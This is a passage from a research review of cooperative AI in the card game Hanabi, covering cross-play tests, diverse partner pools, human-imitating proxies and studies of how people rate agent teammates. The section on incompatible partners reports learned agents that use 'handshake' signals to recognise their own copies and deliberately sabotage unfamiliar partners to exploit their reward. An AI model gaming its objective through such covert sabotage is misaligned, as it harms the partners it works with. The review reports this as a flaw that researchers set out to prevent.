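With two players, the gap has shrunk to 0.03 points. Separately trained agents that use this method score within 0.2 points of Ataraxos, the best two-player agent in self-play. Larger teams still show a small gap, and the five-player result depends heavily on the network. These tests are also harder than the four-player table of 2019, because every player comes from a different training run. In that setting, four agents trained with the low coefficient average 24.59 points when each plays with copies of itself, but 0.31 when the four play together.

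Forkel and colleagues chose the coefficient of 0.05 because it gave the best cross-play in a first set of two-player experiments. They then trained new agents for the table, so the score there isn't simply the best of many attempts. It was the highest two-player cross-play score published at the time, above the 24.30 for off-belief learning. Training one two-player agent took a little over 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 hours for level 6 of off-belief learning.

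More randomness in training does not help in every game. Forkel and colleagues also studied a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice loses 8 points if she shows Bob the animal. Strangers should still choose this, because it earns them 2 points in total, while ending the game earns 1. But with a strong entropy bonus, Bob sometimes guesses wrongly even when he sees the animal, so Alice learns not to show it. With a weaker bonus, the players go back to arbitrary lamp signals. No value of α, the strength of the bonus, produces the best policy for strangers. The same trade-off appeared in Yokai, another cooperative game, where the gap between scores with training partners and scores with strangers closed only when the bonus was so strong that the agents could hardly learn.

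### Is cross-play between training runs a fair test?

In 2020, Hu and colleagues described cross-play as an easily measured proxy for cooperation with unfamiliar partners. If two runs of the same program can't cooperate, they are unlikely to cooperate with agents built differently, let alone with people. A high cross-play score is harder to interpret than a low one, because runs of the same program have much in common besides the method their designers agreed on.

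The Rainbow agents, for example, played very badly with the rule-based bot IGGI. They played well with one another even though nobody had designed them for zero-shot coordination. They probably agreed with one another because they had the same short memory and the same kind of start.

A designer could get perfect cross-play by writing an arbitrary convention into the training code, for example that the alphabetically first colour means "play your newest card". Zero-shot coordination formally rules this out by assuming that actions have no shared names, but real programs can use names. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs for the cat-and-dog game. Many of the programs put the animals and the lamp signals in order and matched first with first, but they disagreed about the order. Some put "cat" before "dog"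 and "on" before "off", so they matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, and matched "cat" with "off". Even alphabetical order would not be a reliable shared rule across languages, because the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

One response is to pair agents trained by different methods, as Keane Lucas and Ross Allen did in 2022. They also proposed a method, Any-Play, meant to do well in such pairings. Their test is closer to ad hoc team play, because the designers no longer have to agree on anything. The pairings with Rank Bot and Color Bot suggest how hard the test can be. But a method that fails it may still succeed at zero-shot coordination, where by definition everyone uses the same method.

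Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, kept the method fixed and varied how it was programmed. Two companies that agreed to use Other-Play would still write their own code, and might choose different networks, learning rates or starting weights. Wolski and colleagues imitated this with 22 versions of Other-Play and trained eight agents with each. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own copies. For the rest, they compared two averages:

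- **Within implementations:** agents from different runs of the same version averaged 4.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.61 to 5.17.
- **Across implementations:** agents from different versions averaged 4.85, with an interval from 4.75 to 4.94.

The difference of 0.04 is well within the margin of error. This supports the usual practice of testing only one implementation, at least for Other-Play. However, the experiment used Yokai, not Hanabi, and the first interval is wide enough that a difference of a few tenths of a point could go undetected. One research team also made all the versions by switching chosen details on and off. Separate teams working only from a written description might produce versions that differ in ways this team did not test.

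Forkel and colleagues paired two-player Hanabi agents trained with different entropy coefficients and found them almost perfectly compatible if both coefficients were high and close together, so designers would not have to agree on the exact value. Agents without a memory of earlier turns needed much higher coefficients than agents with one. This fits poorly with Bard and colleagues' suggestion that a short memory helped the Rainbow agents to agree, though the two studies used different learning algorithms.

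Wolski et al. and Forkel et al. also warn that researchers usually pair every agent with every other and treat the scores as independent, even though many pairs share an agent. Four agents give 12 ordered pairs, and one poor agent affects six of them. The average is still unbiased, but the calculated margin of error is unreliable and often too small. In one version of Yokai, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the rest and would have appeared in 36 of the 56 possible pairings. Wolski et al. therefore used each agent in only one pairing within its own version.

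Forkel and colleagues describe this correction but did not use it for their main Hanabi results, partly because training enough agents would have taken too long. Their two-player scores come from four agents per method, so the lead of about 0.15 points over off-belief learning is less certain than the published error of 0.02 suggests. With four and five players, they trained only as many agents as there are seats, so each cross-play score comes from a single group of agents in different seating orders. These limits do not cast doubt on the main effect, which is 9 points with two players and more than 20 with three or more.

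Cross-play also doesn't directly reward learning about a partner, which was the point of the sample games in Bard and colleagues' ad hoc test. Suppose a partner says "blue" three times during a game, and each time the newest card turns out to be playable. A person would probably catch on and play the newest card after the fourth "blue". Hayler and colleagues point out that off-belief learning discards conventions like this one, formed during play, because it always interprets the past as if the base policy had produced it. Hu and colleagues had already noted that their method lacks this human ability to pick up conventions during a game.

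## Who should the unfamiliar teammates be?

An ad hoc score is an average over a pool of partners, so it only shows how well an agent plays with partners like the ones in that pool. Researchers have looked for better partners than the mixed track's seven bots. Some have generated pools with deliberately varied styles or conventions, some have let agents play with the same partner many times, and some have trained human proxies, which are agents that imitate people. Human proxies are the most relevant partners if the aim is cooperation with people, but the ones now available for testing all learned from players who share one set of written conventions.

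The choice of partners can decide which agent looks better. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) reports two-player scores for versions of Color Bot, which prefers colour hints, and Rank Bot, which prefers rank hints. The bots' partners included an off-belief agent, a "Clone Bot" that imitates people, and two "adversaries" that had each learned to clash with one of those two.

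| | Off-belief agent | Clone Bot | Average | Adversary to off-belief agent | Adversary to Clone Bot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color Bot | 22.52 | 14.09 | 18.3 | 0.44 | 2.65 | 1.5 |
| Rank Bot | 12.21 | 9.25 | 10.7 | 1.10 | 5.95 | 3.5 |

Color Bot scores far higher than Rank Bot with the first two partners. Both bots do badly with the adversaries, but Rank Bot scores more than twice as much.

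### A pool of different styles

*Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) proposed publishing a program that generates partners instead of publishing the partners. If each run produces a new and varied pool, the partners don't have to be kept secret, because entrants can't tune their agents to particular ones.

Their generator uses MAP-Elites, a "quality-diversity" method, which looks for the best agent of each style instead of one best agent overall. In a 2020 follow-up, Canaan and colleagues described style with two numbers from 0 to 1:

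- **Communicativeness** is the share of turns on which an agent gives a hint, counting only turns when the team has a token.
- **Information per played card** is how much an agent knows about the cards it plays. Each card counts 0, 1 or 2, depending on whether the agent knows neither, one or both of its colour and rank. The average is then divided by 2. An agent that plays three cards, knowing both facts about one, one fact about another and nothing about the third, gets (2 + 1 + 0)/3 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

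The 2019 version had used risk aversion, the average probability that a played card would fit. A partner can't calculate this during a game because it depends on the partner's own cards, which the partner can't see.

Dividing each scale into 20 intervals gives 400 niches. The search fills them as follows:

1. It creates an agent with an ordered list of 15 rules from a set of 135. The first 10,000 lists are random, and later ones combine and alter lists that already hold a niche.
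2. The agent plays 100 games with its own copy, which gives its average score and its niche.
3. If the niche is empty, the agent takes it. Otherwise the current holder plays another 100 games, so that it doesn't keep its place through one lucky set, and the better agent stays.

Canaan and colleagues ran this three times, with a million agents each time, and filled 310 or 311 niches per run. Most of the empty niches were for agents that rarely hint but play only cards they know a lot about. Two copies of such an agent would never learn enough to play anything.

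Most of the pool is weak. Its agents average about 10 points with their own copies. The best reached 20.43, although Cui and colleagues write that the method fails to produce agents above 19. Agents from different runs that filled the same niche had, on average, fewer than one rule in the same place in their rule order, and they chose the same action in 62% of game positions. They still scored as well together as with their own copies.

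That compatibility suggests a weakness in the pool, which can vary in style without varying much in convention. Communicativeness is a measure of how much agents hint, regardless of what the hints mean. Two agents could belong to the same niche even if one uses "red" to mean "play your newest card" and the other uses it to mean "play your oldest card", and the search would keep only one of them. In the 2019 pool, agents averaged 8.20 points with their own copies and 6.64 across all pairings. This drop is mild, given that many separately trained self-play agents score near zero together, so most of the pool probably interpreted hints similarly.

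Agents in distant niches, whose styles differ more, still generally played worse together than agents in neighbouring niches. *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (2023) reports the same tendency among learned agents.

The 2020 study also tested how much an agent could gain by adapting to this pool. Canaan and colleagues first found the best available teammate for each niche, then compared three agents across all three pools. An "oracle", which was told its partner's niche and played like the best teammate for it, averaged 12.72 points. A generalist that played the same way with everyone averaged 12.04. An adaptive agent, which had to infer the niche from its partner's moves, averaged 10.35, so it would have scored higher by playing like the generalist.

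Its estimates of information per played card were off by 0.27 on average, more than the width of five niches. Canaan and colleagues think this is because an agent's style depends on its partner. The measurements came from games between copies of the same bot, and a bot's measurements changed when it played with an unfamiliar partner. For example, a bot that plays any card that is likely enough to be playable may need two facts about the card from one teammate, but only one from a teammate who chooses hints better.

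Identifying teammates perfectly gained only 0.7 points, and the generalist reached 95% of the oracle's score, so this pool, like the 2018 one, gave little reward for adapting. But the oracle could only choose among rule lists from the same search, and a better-designed teammate might have gained more.

### Incompatible partners that don't cheat

Cui and colleagues wanted partners that are strong and have different conventions. They tried an obvious method, rewarding a new agent for scoring well with its own copy and badly with an existing agent, which they call the repulser. In a quarter of the training games, the new agent played with the repulser and the reward was reversed. The new agents averaged almost 24 points with their own copies and zero with the repulser.

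They achieved this by cheating. They worked out from their partner's moves whether it was a copy of themselves, and if it wasn't, they lost on purpose by playing cards they knew wouldn't fit. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) calls the signals that make this possible "handshakes". Such agents are useless as test partners because they sabotage every unfamiliar partner, however well it plays.

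Cui and colleagues' own method, ADVERSITY, makes it impossible to tell during training which partner comes next. It builds on off-belief learning, which judges each action in an imagined position instead of the real game. For every decision, the program makes a random choice:

- With probability 1 − p, the imagined partner is the new agent itself and points count as usual. The program draws the hidden cards as if the previous level of the agent had made all the earlier moves.
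- With probability p, the partner is the repulser and points count negatively. The program draws the hidden cards as if the repulser had made all the earlier moves.

Leaving out the usual discount on later points, the value of action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = (1 − p) × E_self[r + V] + p × E_repulser[−r + V]

Here r is the points from the action and the partner's reply, V is the value of what follows, and each E is an average over the imagined positions of that kind.

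Suppose p is 0.25 and playing a hopeless card loses the equivalent of one point. That loss counts as −1 in the three games out of four played with a copy and as +1 in the one played with the repulser. The average is −0.5, so sabotage lowers the agent's reward. Now suppose a hint leads a copy to play the right card, which gains a point, but leads the repulser to play a wrong one, which loses a point. Both outcomes count as +1, so the average is +1. Training therefore favours conventions that lead the agent's copies to play correctly and the repulser to make mistakes.

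Cui and colleagues train seven levels. They start with p at 0.25 and lower it by 0.08 a level until it reaches zero, so the last three levels are ordinary off-belief learning on top of conventions that already differ from the repulser's. They trained three adversaries against each of four repulsers. Each cell gives the result for the simple method, then for ADVERSITY:

| Repulser | Score with own copy | Score with repulser | Score between separate runs | Cards knowingly misplayed per game with repulser |
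|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 23.86 / 24.22 | 0.0 / 1.94 | 0.64 / 24.09 | 2.36 / 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 23.90 / 24.03 | 0.01 / 2.98 | 1.36 / 10.93 | 1.14 / 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 23.90 / 23.94 | 0.0 / 7.48 | 6.22 / 21.38 | 2.17 / 0.05 |
| Off-belief agent | 23.82 / 24.11 | 0.0 / 9.07 | 3.39 / 8.33 | 2.04 / 0.09 |

Off-belief agents knowingly misplay about 0.06 cards a game even with their own copies, so ADVERSITY's rates are close to normal. But this count leaves out blind plays, which are just as harmful, and the simple method's adversary to Color Bot often made those instead. The share of lost lives is a useful second check. The simple method's agents caused 2.67 of the three lost lives in a game, while ADVERSITY's caused 1.42, or about half.

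The adversaries also score higher with some unfamiliar partners than with others, as a reasonable partner should. Rank Bot's adversary learned to point out playable cards with colour hints, and it averages almost 20 points with Color Bot, which it never trained with. This has a drawback for someone building a pool, because a new adversary may largely duplicate a partner already in it.

Separate runs against Color Bot or the off-belief agent produced quite different adversaries, so a tested agent's score could depend on which one was in the pool. The method also takes so much computing power that Cui and colleagues consider it hard to scale to many partners.

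*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* proposes a rival method but recommends ADVERSITY for games like Hanabi, where many different hands are consistent with what a player has observed. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) criticizes ADVERSITY for depending on this ambiguity. It describes a small game with only one possible observation, in which agents can still give up a little of their own team's score to ruin everyone else's, and argues that ADVERSITY would not prevent this. The low misplay counts suggest that this problem matters less in Hanabi.

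Incompatible partners may also be better for testing than for training. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes environments where training with partners chosen for incompatibility never produces the most robust agent.

### Meeting the same partner again

With a sufficiently varied pool, no agent can play well with everyone at first meeting. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, therefore measured how fast agents improve with a new partner. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points an agent misses along the way:

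R_T(i, j) = T × C*_j − E[ Σₜ C_ij(t) ], summed over games t = 1 to T

C_ij(t) is the score of agent i with partner j in game t, and C*_j is the best score possible with partner j. Nekoei and colleagues mostly set C*_j to 25. With that value, an agent that scores 5, 10 and 15 in its first three games has a regret of 75 − 30 = 45. Since regret depends on both how well an agent starts and how fast it learns, they also report scores at several points during adaptation.

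They ask that a partner pool be strong and diverse. Strength is the average of C*_j/25, and diversity is

D = 1 − (average score between different partners)/25

A diversity of 0 means that all partners play perfectly together, and 1 that they always score zero.

This formula doesn't distinguish different conventions from sabotage. In Cui and colleagues' cross-table, the four adversaries from the simple method, which are saboteurs, have a diversity of 0.93, and the four from ADVERSITY have 0.79. Both groups are equally strong, averaging about 24 points with copies of themselves, so choosing a pool by strength and diversity alone would favor the saboteurs.

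Nekoei and colleagues tested five kinds of learned agent with three sets of five partners. The partners' strategies stayed fixed while the tested agent kept training by ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents needed millions of games to adapt to a partner trained by another method. By comparison, Bard and colleagues' sample-limited regime allows about 1.5 million two-player games for learning Hanabi from scratch.

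Playing well with unfamiliar partners at first did not make an agent learn quickly. With the most diverse set of partners, an agent trained with off-belief learning and a plain self-play agent began with equal scores. The self-play agent was ahead after 20,000 games, and the off-belief agent overtook it only after about 200,000. Adding Other-Play made agents adapt worse. Results differed between the three sets of partners, so Nekoei and colleagues ask researchers to describe their partners in full.

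None of these agents had learned how to adapt, so the experiment mainly shows that further training is a very slow way to adjust to a new partner. It's much faster to recognise the partner's strategy from a list, as Goodman's competition agent tried to do. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) tested such an agent in Hanabi with partners whose strategies were missing from its list. In most games, it settled on the listed strategy that scored best with the partner. Nekoei and colleagues object that the list still has to contain a strategy similar to the partner's.

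### Partners that imitate people

Dizdarević and colleagues chose partners that matter in themselves, not just for their variety. Their 2025 Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge uses four human proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They trained the proxies on 147,621 games from the online play site hanab.live, of which 101,096 had two players and 46,525 had three.

The first step is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict a person's move from everything that person had observed. The clones copy people well in familiar positions but can fail badly after an unusual move. Three-player clones scored zero in about 70% of games played with copies of themselves.

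In the second step, the clone practises with copies of itself by reinforcement learning and pays a penalty for moving away from human style. The program minimises

L(θ) = (1 − λ) × L_IPPO(θ) + λ × D_KL(π_clone ‖ π_θ)

L_IPPO is the ordinary loss of independent PPO and falls as the agent plays better. D_KL measures how far the new policy π_θ has moved from the clone:

D_KL(π_clone ‖ π_θ) = Σₐ π_clone(a) × log( π_clone(a) / π_θ(a) )

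Suppose the clone gives a hint with probability 0.8 and discards with probability 0.2. If the new policy uses the same probabilities, the penalty is 0. The penalty is 0.19 if the new policy chooses each action half the time, and 0.83 if it reverses the clone's probabilities. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four proxies.

Without the penalty, agents drift away from human play. In a separate two-player experiment, an agent trained with λ = 0.13 predicted 60% of human moves in games it hadn't seen, while an agent trained with λ = 0 predicted 33% and played poorly with the original clone.

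Dizdarević and colleagues checked the finished proxies in several ways:

| | 2 players, first proxy | 2 players, second proxy | 3 players, first proxy | 3 players, second proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with own copies | 22.55 | 22.97 | 20.88 | 21.21 |
| Gain over its clone | 3.0 | 4.0 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Games scoring zero (its clone) | 0.10% (11.42%) | 0.04% (17.70%) | 0.34% (75.82%) | 0.20% (66.02%) |
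| Human moves predicted exactly | 63% | 63% | 43% | 44% |
| Human move among the likeliest 20% of actions | 95% | 95% | 87% | 88% |

The proxies are up to eight percentage points less accurate than their clones at predicting human moves, but they play much better. They also score well when teamed with the clones. In one three-player test, a clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies. These scores are weaker evidence of human style than the prediction accuracy is, because each proxy began as a clone and the penalty kept it close to one.

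The proxies also match people on Canaan and colleagues' two style measures. In two-player games, people's information per played card is 0.44 and their communicativeness is 0.47, and the proxies are within 0.02 of both. But this check is lenient, because a reckless bot and a skilled human can get the same values. The best evolved bots had between 0.7 and 0.8 information per played card, and Canaan and colleagues suspect that bots below 0.5 mostly play recklessly. The people in this data average about 23 points despite being at 0.44, presumably because they use conventions to work out which partly known cards are safe to play.

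### What the first agents scored

Participants can't download the proxies. They register an experiment in advance and receive a key to play a single run of 1,000 games at each team size through a server. In some three-player games the tested agent fills two of the three seats, whereas in the mixed track it always filled one. Participants may train on a small public set of human games, and in an optional second test their agents predict human moves.

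Dizdarević and colleagues tested several methods themselves. "Best response to a clone" trains a clone on 1,000 human games and then trains a new agent to play with it. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents, in this case 36 agents with four snapshots of each from different stages of training. All scores are strict:

| Agent | 2 players: mean | 2 players: median | 3 players: mean | 3 players: median |
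|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| The proxies' own recipe, with 1,000 human games | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| Clone of 1,000 human games | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *For comparison: best response to a clone of the full data* | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 | 19 |
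| *For comparison: the proxies themselves* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

With three players, the language model DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than any of the trained agents that kept to the data limit. AH2AC2, the paper announcing the challenge, lists the same results as an initial leaderboard. The public leaderboard adds new results automatically, so these scores may no longer be the best.

When the median is far above the mean, an agent usually plays well but sometimes fails completely. Other-Play's two-player median is 19, so about half of its games scored 19 or more. For the mean to be 13.91, the other half must have averaged less than 9. Under strict scoring, the most likely explanation is that many games scored zero. If every nonzero game had scored exactly 19, about 27% of games would have scored zero. Fictitious co-play has almost the same mean but a median of 16, so its typical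 game is worse and it probably fails less often. The 2018 mixed-track results included only means, so they can't show this kind of difference.

The off-belief agent leads the two-player table without having seen any human games. Human data helps a lot when there is enough of it. When a clone learns from the full data, the best response to it gains 3 points with two players and 7 with three. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods make poor use of small human datasets. However, the results compare particular agents more than methods, because the fictitious co-play agent came from a single training run, the Other-Play agent had a simple network without memory, and the off-belief agent was an existing agent from the method's inventors.

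Predicting people and cooperating with their imitators were also different skills. The clone trained on 1,000 games predicted human moves better than any other agent within the data limit, yet it averaged only 2.12 points with the two-player proxies. The best response to a clone was among the worst predictors but scored 19.41.

### Whose play do the proxies represent?

All the training games follow H-Group's conventions, a written system that specifies, for example, which card a player should discard next (the "chop"). Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players learn these techniques gradually and combine them in different ways, so the data contain a range of styles. But someone who learned Hanabi casually may not know the conventions, and an agent that plays well with them could rank low on this test. The players in the data are also skilled, so the test is little evidence of how well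 an agent would cooperate with beginners.

The pool is very small, with only two proxies per team size, and the two are much alike. Dizdarević and colleagues found that they score about as well with each other as with their own copies. The two-player pair scores roughly 22.8 points together, which would give a diversity of about 0.09 by Nekoei and colleagues' formula. An agent that has learned H-Group's conventions can therefore do well with both proxies without adapting to either.

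A proxy can respond to surprising moves within a game because it remembers what has happened, but it learns nothing from one game to the next. A person who lost a life over a misunderstood hint would probably interpret a similar hint differently next time.

Dizdarević and colleagues report no games between people and either the proxies or the leaderboard agents. They leave these to future work and call direct play with people the ultimate validation of their proxies.

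## Do scores with machine teammates predict cooperation with people?

Only weakly. One learned agent averaged 21 points with separately trained versions of itself but 9 with people, and the agents that play best with other kinds of machine are not the ones that people rate highest. Experiments with human players have measured three outcomes, which can diverge:

- **Team score** is the number of points that a person and an agent earn together.
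- **Preference** is which partner people would rather play with.
- **Perceived cooperativity** is how able and willing to cooperate a partner seemed, for instance whether it made its intentions clear and responded to what the person did.

### Team scores with people

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published two-player averages. Four of the agents on their list had played with people:

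| Agent | With its own copy | With other machines | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI (rule-based) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Implicature AI (rule-based) | 18.9 | – | about 15 |
| Simplified Action Decoder with the prediction task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| The same with Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The experiments used different people and different pools of machines, so only large differences in score are meaningful. Still, Intentional AI, the agent with the lowest self-play score, does almost as well with people as the agent with the highest. It chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from its partner, which seems to work better with people than with a copy of itself.

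The two learned agents can be compared more directly because Hu and colleagues tested them with the same 20 people, members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with each agent, in random order and under lenient scoring. Cross-play correctly predicted which agent would do better with people, but not the size of the gap. The agents were 1.4 points apart with other machines and 6.6 points apart with people, though each average with people comes from only 20 games.

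A contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in 2021 reversed the self-play ranking. In it, 21 people each played two games with each of seven agents, which appeared under labels such as "Agent A" and remembered nothing between games. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, describes the winner, Cyclone. It averaged 16.5 points with people, about four more than an off-belief agent. (Kantack gives at least 49 games for each of the main agents, although 21 people playing twice would make 42.)

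Cyclone scores each possible action on 12 factors and multiplies each factor by a weight. Suppose that playing a playable card has a weight of 1, a harmless discard has a weight of 0.1, and no other factor matters. If a card is certainly harmless to discard and 50% likely to be playable, discarding it is worth 0.1 and playing it is worth 0.5, so Cyclone plays it. Kantack found the weights in two steps:

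1. Kantack recorded 376 of their own decisions and looked for the weights that best reproduced them. The resulting clone chose the same action 64% of the time.
2. Kantack then looked for weights that scored well in games with this clone. The new agent cares much more than the clone does about getting its partner to play a playable card. It also discards more, which leaves its partner fewer discards to make.

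The contest's winner, in its finished form, averages only 20.1 points when paired with a copy of itself, so it would have lost to off-belief agents of any level if the contest had compared self-play scores.

Kantack compares Cyclone's 16.5 with an average of 17 for pairs of people on the online play site hanab.live. This is weak evidence that Cyclone is almost as good as a human partner, because the human average varies between samples. Two later samples from the same site average 18.5 and 23.4, and they differ mainly because one leaves out low-scoring and lost games.

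People also find it hard to play with strangers. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a trial in which testers of mixed skill, recruited through Reddit, Board Game Arena, social media and Discord, played with unfamiliar partners under random usernames. Some partners were people with more than 500 hours of experience, and others were agents built with human game records. Two of these agents, a best response to a clone of human play and a program called piKL3 that also searches, scored higher with the testers than the human experts did. The researchers suggest that the training data may partly explain this, because the records came from Board Game Arena, whose players may resemble the testers, while the experts tended to play on other sites.

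### Do people prefer the partner they score more with?

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked 29 people to play one game to learn the interface, then three with SmartBot and three with Other-Play. Participants didn't know which partner they had, and the order varied from person to person. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and participants to prefer it, because it was trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and SmartBot's rules were not designed for that.

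Scores with the two bots did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though about 87 games per bot may be too few to detect a small difference. But people clearly preferred SmartBot to the learned bot, and rated it higher on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and understanding. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, an account of the study for general readers, reports that people found the learned bot unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

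People rated the team higher after higher-scoring games, with correlations of about 0.28, but their ratings of the agent's own play did not correlate significantly with the score. People with more Hanabi experience scored somewhat higher with SmartBot, while the same tendency with Other-Play was not significant.

### Which machine-only measures predict people's ratings?

People's opinions of an AI teammate may depend on more than the score, and researchers would like to predict those opinions without recruiting people for every new agent. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is possible with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with each of two agents, without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each agent did not count. People earned a dollar for every point of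 their average score, so they had a reason to care about it.

After each set of games, people answered six questions about teamwork, trust, predictability and understanding. The researchers added up the answers to get a "teamwork rating" from 0 to 35. They treat it as a measure of preference, though most of the questions come closer to measuring how cooperative the teammate seemed. The table shows how strongly the rating correlates with other measures. A correlation of 0.2 means a measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

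| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random bot |
|---|---|---|
| Team score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play with agents trained by the same method | – | 0.23 |
| Score with other kinds of agent | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How far one player's action predicts the other's next action | 0.52 | 0.33 |
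| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The random bot makes many measures look useful, because almost any measure can distinguish it from a real player. In the more informative right-hand column, an agent's score with other kinds of agent barely predicts its rating, although it looks like the best way to test play with strangers using only machines. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest such scores, 16.4 and 16.1, but people gave them low ratings. Three off-belief agents, at levels 1, 2 and 4, scored between 12.5 and 14.8 with other kinds of agent and received some of the highest ratings. They also had higher team scores with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did.

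The off-belief result shows that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one, which was still an open question in 2021. However, SmartBot's ratings were now only comparable to Other-Play's. Siu and colleagues consider this largely consistent with their earlier study, but it is weaker than the clear preference for SmartBot they found then.

People could also press a button when they found their partner's last move questionable. Of the presses that followed a discard, 13% came after the agent discarded a card that was certain to be playable, given the agent's information. Of the presses that followed a play, 43% came after the agent played a card that was certain not to fit. Agents rarely make these errors in games with other agents, so the errors have little effect on machine-only scores, but they seem to annoy people a great deal. The researchers estimate that discarding known-playable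 cards one percentage point more often would lower the rating by 9 points. This is an extrapolation, because every agent except the random bot discarded such cards on at most about half a percent of its turns.

The small number of agents limits what these correlations can show. A machine-only measure has one value per agent, so the right-hand column compares at most seven values, and only five for cross-play within a method. More participants would make each agent's average rating more precise without increasing the number of agents. Machine-only measures also can't account for differences between two people's ratings of the same agent, which keeps the correlations low. The team score with people does vary from person to person, but its correlation with the rating was still only 0.20.

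### How cooperative does a partner seem?

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires for the third outcome. Their Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's. People rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

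In one of the three studies used to check the scales, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, the rule-based bot Piers from the 2018 mixed track, and a Rainbow agent that had learned by playing with Piers.

| Partner | Perceived cooperativity | Teaming perception |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Piers | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Rainbow | 2.4 | 3.3 |

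Piers differed only slightly from a human partner in perceived cooperativity, and the difference in teaming perception was not statistically significant. Rainbow was far behind on both measures. An agent trained with a single partner tends to play badly with everyone else, so Rainbow's results don't show that people dislike learned agents in general.

The students did not know during the games whether their partner was a person, but the researchers told them before they filled in the questionnaires. Some of the difference between their ratings of the human partner and the bots could therefore come from attitudes to machines. The students' ratings of their own contribution hardly changed, at 4.5 with a person, 4.7 with Piers and 4.6 with Rainbow, so they evidently did not blame themselves for the poor cooperation with Rainbow. Attig and colleagues leave the relationship between the ratings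 and team scores to later studies.

### The convention gap

None of these outcomes shows whether a person and an agent understood each other's hints. A team can score badly because it misread the hints or because it was careless with discards. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, published in September, propose a more direct measure:

Convention gap = average predicted failure rate − observed failure rate

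A play fails if the card doesn't fit. The gap is the failure rate predicted from literal information alone minus the actual failure rate, in percentage points.

In their example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack at 3. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. These possibilities remain:

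| Card | Copies the player can't see | Fits now? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight unseen copies fit, so the predicted failure rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a player made 100 plays like this and only ten failed, the gap would be 52.5 points. (The example assumes that hints say nothing about the player's other cards. In general, the program has to consider all the cards in the hand together.)

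Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold: the shuffle is fair, the player uses only information revealed in the game, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. Every deck order that fits the record of the game is then equally likely, so counting the possibilities gives the true chance of failure. In a simulation of more than two million plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

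They applied the measure to three sets of two-player games. The human pairs come from 425 games on hanab.live. The games between people and AI partners come from a 2017 experiment by Markus Eger and colleagues, with 228 people and three rule-based agents. For the machine pairs, Fukushima and colleagues simulated games among seven rule-based agents, including versions of IGGI, Piers and Flawed. They also measured off-belief agents, whose first level reads past actions almost literally and whose later levels build conventions step by step. (The gaps are calculated before rounding.)

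| Who made the plays | Predicted failure | Observed failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with other people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| – with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
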